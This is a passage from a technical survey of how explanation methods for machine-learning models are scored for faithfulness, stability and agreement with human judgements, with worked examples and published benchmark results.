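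These results depend on how the evaluator ranks negative numbers. If the ranking uses absolute values, the gradient's order becomes a, c, b and its area rises to 0.75, which is worse than random even though the gradient is exact. The area rises because c was pulling the output down, so removing it early raises the output. The area for gradient times input also rises, from 0.42 to 0.53. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says whether the ranking used signed or absolute values.

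### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation

A rationale has no order, so the evaluator removes or keeps all of it at once. For a rationale r,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without r)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency scores are better. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) credits ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models, with making both scores standard. To apply them to an attribution, the evaluator uses its top few features, or a fixed top percentage of them, as the rationale.

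In the three-feature model, the rationale "b" has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.88 = −0.08.

The length of a rationale affects both its sufficiency and its comprehensiveness. A rationale that contains the whole input has a perfect sufficiency of zero, and often a high comprehensiveness too, because removing it leaves nothing. The two scores are therefore of little use for judging whether a short rationale is more faithful than a long one.

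Faithfulness correlation uses the attribution's numbers as well as its ranking. The evaluator draws many random sets of features S, all of the same size, and sets each one to the baseline. For an attribution φ, the score is

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , s(x) − s(x with S at baseline) )

The correlation is computed across the sets, and its best possible value is 1. The three-feature model has three possible pairs. Setting a and b to zero lowers z by 2.4, a and c raises it by 0.6, and b and c lowers it by 1. Gradient times input predicts all three changes exactly, so its correlation with them is 1. The gradient's sums for the same pairs are 5, 2 and −1, and their correlation with the actual changes is only 0.47.

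Doubling every number in the attribution leaves the score unchanged, because a correlation ignores scale, but it would worsen the infidelity score. The size of the sets also matters. Setting a few random pixels in a large photograph to black may barely change the output, and the correlation then depends on tiny differences.

### Prediction gaps and the choice between noise and removal

In their benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues add noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the output when the top k features get noise. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average when the noise goes to all the other features:

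PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise added to the top k features

PGU = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise added to all the other features

A faithful attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The published tests use features that range from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 noisy copies of each input.

This test favours gradients, as noted earlier, and a linear score shows why. If the score has weights wᵢ and every feature in a set S gets independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the expected size of the change is

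σ √(2/π) × √( Σᵢ∈S wᵢ² )

The feature values don't appear in this formula. The set that maximises it contains the features with the largest weights, which is exactly the set that the gradient picks. By contrast, moving feature i to a baseline x′ᵢ changes the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is the feature's contribution. The most important single feature under removal is therefore the one that a contribution method ranks first. In the three-feature model, the two tests order the features in opposite ways:

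| Feature | Expected size of change in z from noise (σ = 0.1) | Size of change in z from setting to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.08 | 2 |
| c | 0.16 | 1 |

The same bias is a likely explanation for the benchmark's results on HELOC, the dataset of applications for home equity credit:

| Method | PGI, logistic regression | PGU, logistic regression | PGI, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
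| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Gradient times input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.042 |

SHAP's PGI of 0.045 is much closer to the random baseline's 0.039 than to the gradient's 0.076. These scores are not enough to conclude that SHAP is nearly useless on this dataset, because they don't measure how it would have done if the test had moved features to SHAP's baseline.

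One exception to the pattern is the neural network trained on German Credit, another of the benchmark's lending datasets. Gradient times input has a PGI of 0.065 there and SHAP has 0.063, both higher than the gradient's 0.056. Many of the dataset's features are categories that the software codes as 0 or 1, and the test flips these values instead of adding noise. Flipping a 1 to a 0 amounts to removing the category, which may be why the contribution methods do better.

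The published gaps probably cover only the top quarter of the 23 features, as the benchmark's agreement scores do. If the gaps were averaged over every k, random rankings would have about the same PGI and PGU, but on HELOC the random PGU is 2.5 times the random PGI.

### The out-of-distribution confound

Unlike adding small noise, removing features often produces an unrealistic input. A photograph with blacked-out patches, or a sentence with most of its words missing, is an out-of-distribution input, so the model's score may fall because the input is unfamiliar and not because the model has lost the features it relied on.

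Suppose a lender trains two networks on applicants with incomes from 2 to 20 (in units of $10,000). Within that range, both networks add 2 points to the score for each unit of income. Below 2, where there was no training data, one network continues the straight line and the other stays flat. For an applicant with an income of 5, setting income to zero lowers the first network's score by 10 and the second's by 6. The networks give identical scores to every applicant in the training range, yet a removal test rates the same explanation differently for each network.

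Both marks could be called correct, since each describes how that network responds to an income of zero. But someone who reads that income mattered to a decision is probably thinking of applicants like the ones the lender sees, and the test did not measure how the network responds to their incomes.

Unfamiliar inputs may change which explanation ranks first, because they don't necessarily lower every score by the same amount. Explanations select different shapes, and a model may handle hundreds of scattered black pixels in a photograph better or worse than one solid black patch. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that a common removal score sometimes rated completely random explanations above explanations that agreed with the ground truth.

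### Retraining the model or filling in the gaps

Hooker and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), in 2019. The evaluator computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new model on the altered images. The altered test images therefore resemble the new model's training data. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels carried information that it couldn't get from the remaining ones, and the attribution scores well. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better on this test than a random ranking.

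Rong and colleagues identified a problem with retraining in 2022. As Zheng and colleagues explain, the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. If an explanation method correctly finds the animal in each photograph, removing those pixels might leave a cat-shaped hole for cats and a dog-shaped hole for dogs. The new model can then classify the photographs by the shape of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

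Redundant features can also mislead ROAR. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explanation identifies the first as important, but when that feature is removed, the new model learns to use the second and loses no accuracy. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed features held that the remaining ones lack, not how much the original model relied on them. It also requires training a new model for each explanation method, which takes a lot of computation when there are many to compare.

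Rong and colleagues proposed remove and debias (ROAD) as an alternative to retraining the model. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the outline of the removed region is harder to detect. They reported that this made evaluations more consistent and avoided up to 99% of the computation that retraining needs.

ROAD's filling can restore information that the evaluator meant to remove. If a removed pixel had a brightness of 112 and its neighbours have 100 and 120, filling it with their average, 110, barely changes the image. This is most likely in smooth regions, where neighbouring pixels are similar. An explanation that selects a smooth object could then score badly even if the model relies on that object. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) raise this concern in *AIM* and note that the leftover information can make ROAD's rankings look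 consistent even if they are wrong.

### Fine-tuning on altered inputs

Zheng and colleagues also train the model on inputs with missing features, but they choose those features at random. Their method, fine-tuned fidelity, starts by fine-tuning the trained model on inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements removed. Because the removals don't depend on any explanation, the pattern of missing elements can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method.

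The evaluation then removes a random selection of the features that the explanation ranks highest. If the explanation contains s features out of n, and the evaluator wants to remove a fraction α of them, the number removed is

number removed = min(α × s, β × n)

For example, suppose an explanation covers 300 of an image's 1,000 pixels and α is 0.5. The test would normally remove 150 pixels, but with β at 0.1 it removes only 100. This limit keeps the amount of damage within the range the model saw during fine-tuning. The score is the loss of accuracy:

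FFid⁺ = mean of [ 1(f(x) = y) − P(f(x′) = y) ]

Here y is the true label. The first term is 1 if the model classifies the original input correctly and 0 otherwise, and the second is the probability that it classifies the input correctly after the random removals. A higher FFid⁺ is better. FFid⁻ instead removes features from outside the explanation, and a lower score is better.

Zheng and colleagues tested fine-tuned fidelity by adding random errors to an explanation method to make progressively worse versions of it, so they knew how a good metric should rank them. Fine-tuned fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did on images, time series and text. Zheng and colleagues also show that the score for a faithful explanation stays level over ranges of explanation size, and that the number of features that mattered can be determined from the positions of the steps between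 those ranges.

The test of the metric assumes that the original explanation method was reasonably faithful, since adding errors to a bad explanation need not make it worse. The score also counts only changes in the predicted class, so an explanation gets no credit for finding features that lower the model's confidence without changing the prediction.

Removing only some of the features an explanation names can hide their effect when any one of them is enough to produce it. The earlier film-review model adds 0.6 to its score for "negative" if the review contains "dull", "awful" or both. If the explanation names both words and the test removes only one, the score still includes the 0.6. The test would find no effect, even though removing both words would have a large one.

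Basu and Chakraborty object that a score computed after fine-tuning applies to a different model. An auditor wants to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model a company has deployed, and fine-tuning changes how that model responds to missing features. This objection is serious for audits. It matters less to a researcher who wants to compare explanation methods in general, provided that fine-tuning doesn't change which features the model relies on, which the researcher would need to check. Basu and Chakraborty also point out that fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset.

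### Replacing features with adversarial values

Hsieh and colleagues propose replacing features with values chosen to mislead the model. Their method, adversarial information masking, first makes an adversarial copy of the whole input by adding a little random noise and then taking ten small steps, each moving the features in the direction that most increases the model's error. They limit the total change to keep the copy close to the original, and set the limit so that the model's accuracy on the copies is about the same as guessing.

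The evaluator then copies adversarial values into some of the original input's features. One curve replaces the highest-ranked features first, and another replaces the lowest-ranked first. With K steps, the area between the curves is

ABC = (1/K) Σₖ [ Acc(lowest first) − Acc(highest first) ] / [ Acc(original) − Acc(all replaced) ]

Both accuracies in the numerator are measured after k steps. A faithful ranking gives a large positive area. A random ranking should give an area of zero, so a nonzero area for random rankings is a sign that the operator is biased.

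Hsieh and colleagues compared adversarial values with zeros and with a version of ROAD extended to other kinds of data. They used nine datasets of images, audio and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. The area for random rankings was generally closer to zero with adversarial values. Adversarial values also gave the most consistent rankings of explanation methods across the two removal orders in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature, compared with 10 for the extended ROAD and 8 for zeros.

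The choice of operator also decided which explanation method came out as the most faithful:

| Type of data | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveform | Gradient (absolute) | Integrated gradients (absolute) | Integrated gradients (absolute) |
| Audio spectrogram | SmoothGrad (absolute) | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
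| EEG, by electrode | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient times input (absolute) | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-CAM++ build heatmaps from a network's later layers, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of noisy gradients. The interpolation and zeros operators gave the same best-scoring method in four of six rows, but adversarial values never gave the same one as either of them.

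Adversarial values may favour gradient methods, for much the same reason that small noise does. The adversarial steps follow the model's own gradients. If the score is linear and every feature can move by at most ε, each one moves by ε in the direction that lowers the score, so replacing feature i lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. The best possible ranking then orders features by the absolute value of the gradient. In the audio and EEG rows of the table, a gradient or SmoothGrad method scores best every time with adversarial values, whereas with zeros, integrated gradients scores best in three of the five. The bias should be weaker in deep networks, because the gradients change as the adversarial copy moves away from the original.

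The low bias on random rankings shows that adversarial replacement doesn't reward uninformative rankings, but it could still score rankings by sensitivity above rankings by contribution. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistent rankings aren't necessarily unbiased. They haven't tested the method on language models, where an evaluator can make small adversarial changes to words only by altering the embeddings.

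### Comparing with random rationales of equal size

Basu and Chakraborty keep the damaged inputs and measure how much of the score the damage accounts for. They compare each rationale with 50 random rationales of the same length, all tested with the same operator. If deleting most of a sentence confuses the model regardless of which words remain, it also affects the random rationales' scores, so the comparison largely cancels the effect.

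Their score measures how much of the model's prediction survives when the test keeps only the rationale:

retention = (s(rationale kept) − s(empty input)) / (s(original) − s(empty input))

Subtracting the score for an empty input removes any bias the model has toward one label when given no text. A retention of 1 means the rationale alone preserves the whole prediction. The win rate is the share of the 50 random rationales with a lower retention than the rationale being scored.

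Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive", and an empty input scores 0.50. They apply two operators:

| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens to the other words | The test removes them | Words from other examples replace them |
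| Score with the rationale kept | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Retrieval infill keeps the text at its original length and avoids words typical of one label. Basu and Chakraborty call the rationale faithful under deletion but only weakly faithful under infill, although the infill result of 68% is above their 60% cut-off for "faithful".

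The example also shows that 50 random rationales can establish little about one short text. A win rate of 92% means that the rationale beat 46 of the 50. The other four did at least as well, so the p-value is (4 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. Five words allow only ten different pairs, so about five of the 50 random pairs would be the rationale itself. Since a rationale can't beat itself, even a perfect one would average a win rate of 90%. Such repeats are rare in longer texts, and averaging over many texts makes the win rates more precise.

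The full experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four tasks, all in English, were judging the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST-2) and of long reviews (IMDB), deciding how two sentences relate logically (e-SNLI), and sorting news stories by topic (AG News). For up to 500 texts per task, Basu and Chakraborty selected the 20% of words or word pieces ranked highest by attention weights or gradients.

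#### Disagreement between the operators

Some average win rates changed dramatically with the operator:

| Model and task | Explanation | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Attention | 60.6% | 52.4% |

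The largest gap is 44 points, enough to move attention from slightly better than gradients to worse than random. For most of the models, infill gave higher win rates than deletion on the long IMDB reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while infill preserves the review's length.

Such large gaps were unusual. For attention, the median gap across the 28 combinations of model and task was about 3 points, and only four gaps exceeded 10. In five of the 28, switching operators moved the win rate across 55%, the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. An evaluator would therefore usually have reached the same verdict with either operator, but couldn't have known in advance which cases were exceptions.

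The researchers recommend reporting both operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. They support this with four film-review phrases in which the gradient picked out an uninformative word, usually "a", and won 0% of comparisons under both operators. This is weak support, because they judged these explanations wrong by looking at the words, and their win rates did not detectably correlate with agreement with human rationales. Two operators can also agree because they share a flaw. Both operators here keep the rationale and destroy the rest of the input, so neither tests what happens when the rationale is missing.

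#### Explanations that did worse than random

Under deletion, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 English settings (seven models, four tasks and two explanation methods). Fourteen of those 18 settings used gradients and four used attention. Raw sufficiency scores would not have shown this, because they don't indicate what a random rationale would score.

Many of these results are close to chance. The win rate is between 45% and 50% in half of the 18 settings, and the published confidence intervals for other settings are as wide as ±5.5 points. The win rate is below 40% in only two settings, both using gradients: GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%).

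Another problem with the GPT-2 result is that the model could barely do the task. It got 31% of the e-SNLI examples right with the standard prompt, while guessing among the three answers would get about a third. With a different prompt, the gradient's win rate rose from 14.7% to 68.6%, but accuracy was still only 34%. It is hard to say what a faithful explanation of near-random answers should look like.

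Even so, gradients probably didn't produce most of the poor results by chance. A gradient measures how the prediction changes when a word's embedding moves slightly, whereas this test discards whole words. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients often gave the most weight to function words at the start of a sentence. The model may be sensitive to small changes in those words, but keeping only them preserves very little of the prediction. The results are therefore better evidence that the gradients failed as rationales than that they mismeasured the model's sensitivity.

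Win rates for attention varied even more across six languages other than English, from 12.0% to 82.7%. For GPT-2, the win rate was 15.8% on French film reviews but 37.6% on English reviews translated into French. The choice of texts therefore accounts for some of the apparent differences between languages.

#### Raw scores and win rates

Basu and Chakraborty also applied raw scores and win rates to reasoning steps written by ten larger models, removing or keeping each step as a whole. The two measures led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 comparisons, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering common-sense questions, the steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat random steps only 19% of the time. Removing almost any steps changed the answer, so a high raw score was weak evidence about the particular steps.

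The count of disagreements depends on the researchers' cut-offs, which were 0.5 for comprehensiveness and 55% for the win rate. A stricter cut-off for the raw score would have produced fewer favourable verdicts. But a raw score doesn't compare an explanation with chance, whatever the cut-off, and this is the main reason to add random rationales to any of the scores in this section. Adding them takes about 50 times as much computation, or about 15 minutes per model and dataset on a single high-end graphics card for models of this size.

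### The number of words kept

Random rationales of equal length make a comparison fair at one length, but the result can depend on which length the evaluator chooses. Basu and Chakraborty varied the length for GPT-2 on German customer comments. When the rationale was the top 10% of words, gradients had a win rate of 54.5% and attention 47.2%. At 50% of words, gradients fell to 42.0% and attention rose to 66.6%. The choice of length could make either method look more faithful, so evaluators should report several lengths or fix one before seeing the results.

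Soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid the cut-off by blanking out a random part of each word's embedding, instead of keeping or deleting whole words. Soft sufficiency keeps more of a word's embedding the higher the word's attribution.

When each attribution score sets the share of a word's embedding to keep, two explanations can rank the words identically but keep different amounts of the input. For a four-word sentence, scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) keep 75% of the input on average, while scores of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) keep only 25%. The first explanation will usually score better on sufficiency just because it keeps more of the input.

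One correction is to rescale the attributions so that they all keep the same expected share of the input. Another is to shuffle each attribution's numbers among the words and score the shuffled version too. Shuffling doesn't change the total amount kept, so if the original scores better than its shuffled copies, the difference must come from which words got the large numbers.

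## Scoring the coherence of heatmaps and feature rankings

Gradient comparisons and removal tests check an explanation against the model, while coherence scores compare it with other references, such as a second explanation from the same method, explanations of similar inputs, or the reasons people would give. Different coherence scores need different procedures, and some can be perfect even when the explanation has nothing to do with the model.

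### Coherency and ADCC

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues proposed a score called coherency, which measures how consistent a heatmap is with itself, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021). They designed it for class activation mapping (CAM), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. These methods add up the channels of a late network layer, weighting each by its importance to the predicted class, then set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

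The evaluator scales the heatmap H(x) to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each pixel of the image by its heatmap value, which darkens everything the heatmap doesn't highlight. The method then explains the darkened image, and coherency is the correlation between the two heatmaps:

coherency = corr( H(x), H(x ⊙ H(x)) )

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Poppi and colleagues rescale the correlation from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so two unrelated heatmaps score 0.5.

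The same calculation can be applied to the three-feature model from earlier sections, z = 4a + b − 2c with a = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 0.5. Gradient times input is (0.4, 2, −1). Setting the negative value to zero and dividing by the largest value gives a heatmap of (0.2, 1, 0). Multiplying the input by this heatmap gives (0.02, 2, 0), and repeating the steps on the result gives a second heatmap of (0.04, 1, 0). The coherency is 0.99. But a method that returned (0, 0, 1) for every input would have a coherency of 1, even though it would attribute a high output entirely to c, the only feature that lowers it. Poppi and colleagues note that coherency is highest when a method doesn't respond to changes in the image.

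They therefore combine coherency with two other scores. Complexity is the average value of the heatmap, so a lower value means that less of the image is highlighted. Average drop is the share of its confidence that the model loses when it sees the darkened image instead of the original, with any gain counted as zero. The combined score, ADCC, is a harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

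For a heatmap with an average drop of 0.10, a complexity of 0.30 and a coherency of 0.90, ADCC is 3 / (1.11 + 1.43 + 1.11) = 0.82. Published versions of the formula differ. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) defines coherency as the correlation without rescaling, which is 0.80 here and lowers ADCC to 0.79.

A harmonic mean is close to zero if any one component is. Poppi and colleagues demonstrated this with a fake method whose heatmap is 1 at every pixel except the top-left one. The darkened image is then almost identical to the original, so the fake method had a smaller average drop than every real method on all six networks they tested. It also had perfect coherency, but its complexity was at the maximum, which reduced its ADCC to almost zero.

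The equal weights in ADCC can determine which method ranks higher. Score-CAM weights each channel by the model's confidence when given only the regions where that channel is active. On VGG-16, it had an ADCC score of 82%, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM came out ahead, with 76.1% to Score-CAM's 75.4%. Score-CAM had a smaller drop in confidence there (7% compared with 28%) and higher coherency (98% compared with 83%), but its heatmaps were nearly twice as complex. Giving complexity slightly less weight would have put Score-CAM first on both networks.

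#### A fixed blob in the centre

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle of the picture. Suppose a method therefore returns the same bright central blob for every image and every model. Its coherency is 1 because it returns the same blob for the darkened image. If the blob covers 30% of the image and usually contains the object, the average drop could plausibly be as low as 0.10.

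| Heatmap | Average drop | Complexity | Coherency | ADCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From a real method | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Central blob | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 at almost every pixel | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 at almost every pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With these illustrative numbers, the blob scores better than the real method, and it would still tie with an average drop of 0.18. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) warned in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* that meaningless heatmaps with high coherency are easy to construct, and that ADCC would have the same problem.

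Domeniconi and colleagues confirmed this for the third kind of heatmap in the table. They tested three meaningless heatmaps on 1,000 photographs and four networks. One of them, HalfCAM, is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. It therefore only dims the image, and the networks mostly still recognise what the image shows. HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

Their replacement, ARCC, uses ROAD, a removal test from the previous section, instead of average drop. Here ROAD compares removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. HalfCAM scores badly because it barely ranks the pixels. The central blob does rank them, and on centred photographs removing the middle first would probably lower the model's confidence faster than removing the edges first, so ARCC could still rate the blob well. A better safeguard is to use images with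 objects in random positions, as Domeniconi and colleagues do in a synthetic dataset of small shapes on busy backgrounds.

A faithful heatmap can also have low coherency. A darkened photograph is an out-of-distribution input, and the model may rely on different regions for it than for the original. A faithful method should then return a different heatmap, which lowers the coherency score.

Researchers still use these scores. *JAFAR* (2025) reports coherency and ADCC for Grad-CAM heatmaps from a vision transformer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses ADCC as one of its three main measures, but notes that such measures may not fully capture how well a heatmap explains the model.

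### Stability across similar inputs

Stability scores test whether similar inputs get similar explanations. The local Lipschitz score is the largest change in the explanation E relative to the change in the input, over all small changes δ:

L(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

A lower score means a more stable explanation. For the bank's model from the first section, 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5 × years, the gradient is the same for every applicant, so its Lipschitz score is 0, the best possible. Gradient times input has a score of 3, because raising debt by 0.1 changes debt's attribution by 0.3. Both methods' attributions are exact, and gradient times input looks less stable only because its attributions depend on the individual applicant's values.

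The score also depends on the units of each feature. The OpenXAI benchmark avoids this with relative stability, which divides the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input, the output or the network's internal representation. For a linear model, gradient times input always has a relative input stability of 1, because a 10% rise in debt raises the attribution for debt by 10%.

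Relative output stability can give a correct explanation a bad score. In the three-feature model, raising a by 0.1 and c by 0.2 leaves z at 1.4. Gradient times input correctly changes from (0.4, 2, −1) to (0.8, 2, −1.4), because a now adds more to z and c subtracts more. The metric divides this change by the change in output, which is zero, so the explanation appears infinitely unstable.

Sometimes an attribution is unstable because the model is. If an attribution accurately reports the gradients of the rippled score from an earlier section, x + 0.01 × sin(1000x), its Lipschitz score is in the thousands. Smoothing the attribution would make it more stable, but it would no longer describe how the model responds to very small changes.

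An explanation that never changes gets a perfect stability score, so stability should be measured alongside a second metric that checks whether explanations change when the basis for the model's predictions changes.

### The COSE score

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji combine the two requirements. They alter images in ways that could occur naturally, such as changing the contrast or flipping the picture, and compare the heatmaps before and after. If the alteration moved the object, they first reverse the movement on the second heatmap, so a heatmap that follows a dog across the picture counts as unchanged. They measure similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and is 1 if they are identical.

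- **Consistency** is the average similarity over pairs with the same prediction.
- **Sensitivity** is the average of 1 minus the similarity over pairs with different predictions. The prediction may differ because the image changed or because one heatmap comes from an earlier stage of the model's training.

COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

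A method with a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 has a COSE of 0.62. The central blob has a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is also 0.

A slightly more elaborate fake would score high on both consistency and sensitivity. Suppose a method puts a blob in the top-left corner whenever the model predicts "cat" and in the bottom-right whenever it predicts "dog". The blob stays in place when a change in colour or contrast doesn't affect the prediction, and it moves when the prediction changes. However, the heatmaps reveal only the predicted class, which the user already knows.

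Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets with four network designs. Grad-CAM had the highest average COSE at 64.7%, followed by a version of integrated gradients that blurs the image (63.2%) and ordinary integrated gradients (61.3%). Grad-CAM did much worse with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on a dataset of 200 bird species, where it scored 44.0% and integrated gradients scored 60.1%. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too large to capture small differences between species.

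Sensitivity assumes that a different prediction requires a different heatmap. But a network could use the beak to identify two different bird species. A faithful heatmap would highlight the beak both times, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, not what it looks like. The assumption seems least safe for closely related birds, whose distinguishing features are often on the same part of the body.

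### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, a benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (April 2026), also measures stability only over pairs of images with the same predicted class. They argue that the explanation is expected to change when the prediction does, so such a change doesn't show that the explanation method is fragile. They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them. Their composite score is the average of SSIM, the rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 values (the number shared by both heatmaps divided by the number in either).

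The following results are averages over four networks on ImageNet photographs. GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients. The last column shows the rank correlation converted back to its original scale.

| Method | SSIM | Rescaled rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Composite | Rank correlation before rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.93 |
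| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.21 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.16 |

The last column doesn't support Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's claim that LIME's 0.582 shows it preserves the ranking of features comparatively well even though the highlighted regions move. Two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 after rescaling, and LIME's actual correlation is only 0.16. An overlap score of 0.06, by contrast, is low but far above chance, because two random sets of 100 from a heatmap's 150,528 values would have almost no overlap. Averaging the components hides how each compares with chance.

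Grad-CAM's lead is at least partly due to its low resolution. On a typical convolutional network, it produces a 7 × 7 grid and enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels, so each original value spreads over an area about 32 pixels wide. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small disturbances. This makes the heatmap steadier, but doesn't show that the network used the whole highlighted area.

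Unlike COSE, the suite's formulas compare heatmaps without first reversing a rotation or shift. A method whose heatmap correctly moves with a rotated dog loses points, while the central blob gets a perfect composite score of 1. In the suite's results, rotations and shifts disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise do (0.497 compared with 0.557), but this may partly reflect heatmaps that moved with the object.

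The number of pairs that kept their prediction is also uncertain. The published rates average about 13% across types of alteration but about 35% across datasets, although both averages should cover the same experiments. Many predictions may have changed because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar didn't train the networks for two of the three datasets. For COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they replaced each network's final layer and did no further training. The ImageNet results are therefore the most reliable.

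Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that the suite measures stability, not faithfulness, and that a perfectly stable method can highlight irrelevant features. Keeping the predicted class fixed also doesn't ensure that the model relies on the same features. It may recognise a dog by its face in one photograph and by its legs after the photograph is rotated. The model's confidence may also fall a long way without changing the class, which they acknowledge their filter doesn't detect.

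### Agreement with what people marked

Different methods often produce very different heatmaps for the same image. Nieradzik and colleagues found an average correlation between methods of 0.48 on one network and 0.22 on another. Researchers can use human judgement to choose between methods, usually by asking people to mark the relevant region or words and measuring how much each explanation overlaps with what they marked.

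Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of features that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either:

IoU = |R ∩ M| / |R ∪ M|

where R is the rationale and M is the set that people marked. If annotators mark "dull" and "overlong" in a film review and the rationale is "dull", "overlong" and "the", the IoU is 2/3. The length of the rationale limits the score. With a rationale of six words and only two marked words, the IoU can't exceed 2/6, however good the explanation is.

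The pointing game checks only whether the highest value in a heatmap falls inside a box around the object. If the box covers 40% of the image, a random pixel hits it 40% of the time, and a heatmap with just a central blob hits it whenever the box includes the centre. Results therefore need to be compared with both baselines.

Both scores measure plausibility, so a faithful heatmap of a flawed model scores poorly. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a model that detects tumours on X-rays from a small cross at the bottom of every positive image. A developer could treat the low overlap as a warning and run a removal test on the cross to help establish whether the model relies on it or the heatmap is wrong.

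#### Predicting human ratings

Marked regions can't measure everything people want from an explanation, such as ease of understanding. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected about 633,000 ratings of explanations for image classifiers from 24 participants. Five people answered six questions about each explanation. One was whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves, and others covered trust, ease of understanding, and how much the explanation changed when the image did.

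They then trained a network, PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. A pretrained vision-language model turns the image, with the heatmap laid over it, into a list of numbers. A small network predicts the most common rating from these numbers and the class label. Explanations that list concepts, such as "fur" or "wheels", are written as sentences and go through the same process, so the score can compare them with heatmaps. The predictions were best for the questions about trust and about matching the participant's own explanation.

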